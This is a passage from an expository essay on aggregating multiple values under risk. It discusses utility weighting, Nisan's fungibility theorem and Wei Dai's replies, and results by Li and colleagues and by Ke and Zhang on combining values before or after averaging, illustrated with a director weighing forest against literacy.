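The theorem doesn't determine the weights or establish that a person's VNM utility also measures their welfare, which Dietrich doubts. Peitler and Schlag add assumptions that determine the weights. One version gives each person a utility of 0 for the worst option currently available and 1 for the best, then adds up the utilities. Another uses the worst and best of all conceivable options in the setting.

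The choice of weights can reverse a decision. In one example, a company charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. The single price raises consumers' total surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) from $71,250 to $82,500. But if each group's best and worst prices set the ends of its utility scale, students' utility falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while adults' utility rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the two groups are the same size, the sum of utilities is higher with separate prices.

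Peitler and Schlag's weights are based on treating people alike, which is reasonable for people but gives the director no reason to treat forest and literacy alike, so she has to supply her own weights. If she instead took the ranges from whichever options were available, dropping the best forest project could also change how much she would give up for the remaining ones.

### The Pareto argument for fixed weights

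Nisan's essay *A fungibility theorem* restates an argument by Stuart Armstrong that doesn't assume the VNM axioms. It addresses people who violate those axioms and want to know what they are losing.

Suppose the director accepts a project that destroys 3 square kilometres of forest and teaches 100 adults to read, but rejects another that would destroy 1 square kilometre and teach the same number. If she swapped her decisions, she would save 2 square kilometres of forest and teach as many people. To avoid such losses, she needs a consistent rate of exchange between forest and literacy.

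For the general argument, plot the expected forest and expected literacy of every plan she could adopt. If she can choose between two plans at random, she can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the set of points has no dents. Now take a plan that she can't improve in one respect without making it worse in the other. No available point lies above it and to the right, so we can draw a straight line through it that has all the available points on one side. The slope of the line gives two weights, and the plan maximises

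k₁E[x] + k₂E[y].

*Proof of fungibility theorem* gives the proof for any finite number of values. An unimprovable plan exists if the set of available points is bounded and includes its edges, but otherwise might not. One of the weights can be zero.

Wei Dai replied in the comments that the weights may change with the options available, as they do for the director who averages first. If she can choose (9, 1), (1, 9) or any lottery between them, she takes the fair coin, which averages (5, 5), and the line between the two options corresponds to equal weights. If we replace (1, 9) with (1, 5), she prefers a lottery with a 56% chance of (9, 1), which averages (5.5, 2.75), and the new line corresponds to giving literacy twice the weight of forest. Each choice is unimprovable on its own list. But no fixed pair of weights produces both, because with equal weights she would take (9, 1) outright from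 the second list, and with double weight on literacy she would take (1, 9) outright from the first.

Nisan answers that she should choose one plan for all the lists she might face. If the two lists are equally likely, her choices give her 5.25 square kilometres and 387.5 adults on average. She could instead take (9, 1) outright from the second list and use a lottery with only a 28% chance of (9, 1) on the first. That would give her 6.125 square kilometres and the same expected number of adults. So her two choices together waste forest, even though neither can be improved on its own.

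But this doesn't fully answer Wei Dai. The weights now depend on how likely she thinks each list is, and a plan that looks unimprovable today may have looked improvable yesterday. Nisan accepts in an addendum that it is unclear whether she should use her current beliefs or her earlier ones. Wei Dai also asks what the weights contribute if she must first find her preferred plan by some other method, such as a bargaining rule, in order to calculate them. The argument gives her a good reason to keep the same rate of exchange within a plan, but it doesn't tell her which rate to use. It also can't justify a preference for the coin flip, because whenever a lottery maximises a weighted sum of expected amounts, each of its prizes does too.

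A more serious reply is that expected amounts may be the wrong target. Nisan assumes that the director wants as much as possible of each value in expectation, other things being equal. This is false if her composite is xy and she computes it before averaging over the chances. A coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) has average amounts of (5, 5) and an expected product of 41. Replacing it with a sure (5.5, 5.5) would count as an improvement under the theorem, since expected forest and expected literacy both rise, but it would make her worse off, since the expected product falls to 30.25.

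The sum-of-logs director has a similar complaint, since she prefers a sure (3.5, 3.5) to that flip even though the flip's average amounts are higher. She can fix this by listing ln x and ln y as her values instead of x and y. The theorem then leads to a weighted sum of logs, combined before averaging over the chances. The director with xy can't do the same with one value for each cause, because she would have to list the product as a single value, leaving the theorem nothing to combine.

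### Why there is no compromise

Li and colleagues show that no formula keeps the advantages of both orders if the components interact. As in their theorem about additive composites, they ask whether a better result on one side of the coin always helps, and whether a better gamble on one component always does.

| Procedure | A better result on one side always helps | A better gamble on one component always helps |
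|---|---|---|
| Combining first with ln x + ln y | yes | yes |
| Combining first with ln(x + y) | yes | no |
| Averaging first with ln E[x] + ln E[y] | no | yes |

Averaging first can lower the value of a flip when one of its results improves. Under this method, the flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has a value of 3.22. If the result on tails changes from (1, 9) to (10, 1), the director thinks the new result is better, because ln 10 is more than ln 9. But the average amounts become (9.5, 1), and the value of the flip falls to 2.25.

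The additive composite passes both tests only because it leaves out interactions. Li and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1948 paper by André Nataf, but argue that its consequences are wider than people had realised. With a single component, theorists often relax expected utility a little and keep the principle that improving any part improves the whole. With two or more components, this is no longer possible. Anyone who wants interactions and calculates in steps must choose one order of calculation and give up the interactions that only the other order allows.

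Dropping expected utility doesn't help, as one of their examples shows. A manager adds up payments at two dates and then gives extra weight to the worse of two equally likely totals. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and the later payment is 2 on tails and nothing on heads. The manager then prefers an early payment of 1 on heads to the same payment on tails, because totals of 1 and 2 are less risky than totals of 0 and 3. If the later payment comes on heads instead, the manager prefers the early payment on tails. The manager meant to change only the attitude to risk, but now can't rank the early gambles without knowing about the later one.

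The conflict can disappear if the agent never faces certain combinations, for instance because only one date ever has a payment. Li and colleagues don't find this a convincing defense of a principle, since a sound principle should still hold when we add the missing combinations.

Ke and Zhang (2024), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, include both orders in a broader model called hierarchical expected utility. The model also covers a third approach, in which the agent evaluates the risk in each component recursively, one after another. An analyst can infer from the agent's preferences which components she groups together and in what order she deals with them, rather than assuming a procedure, but the procedures can still lead to different choices.

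For instance, a director might average literacy separately for each possible area of forest, apply the sum of logs to each pair, and then average over the areas. If separate coins decide whether each amount is 1 or 9, literacy averages 5 at either area, and she values the lottery at 2.71. This recursive method gives a value between the 2.20 from combining first and the 3.22 from averaging first. But when a single coin decides both amounts, knowing the area of forest tells her the literacy. She then values a flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) at 2.20, and a flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) at the same amount. The lottery with separate coins is equivalent to a coin toss between those two flips, yet she values it at 2.71, so she too prefers a lottery to both of its prizes.
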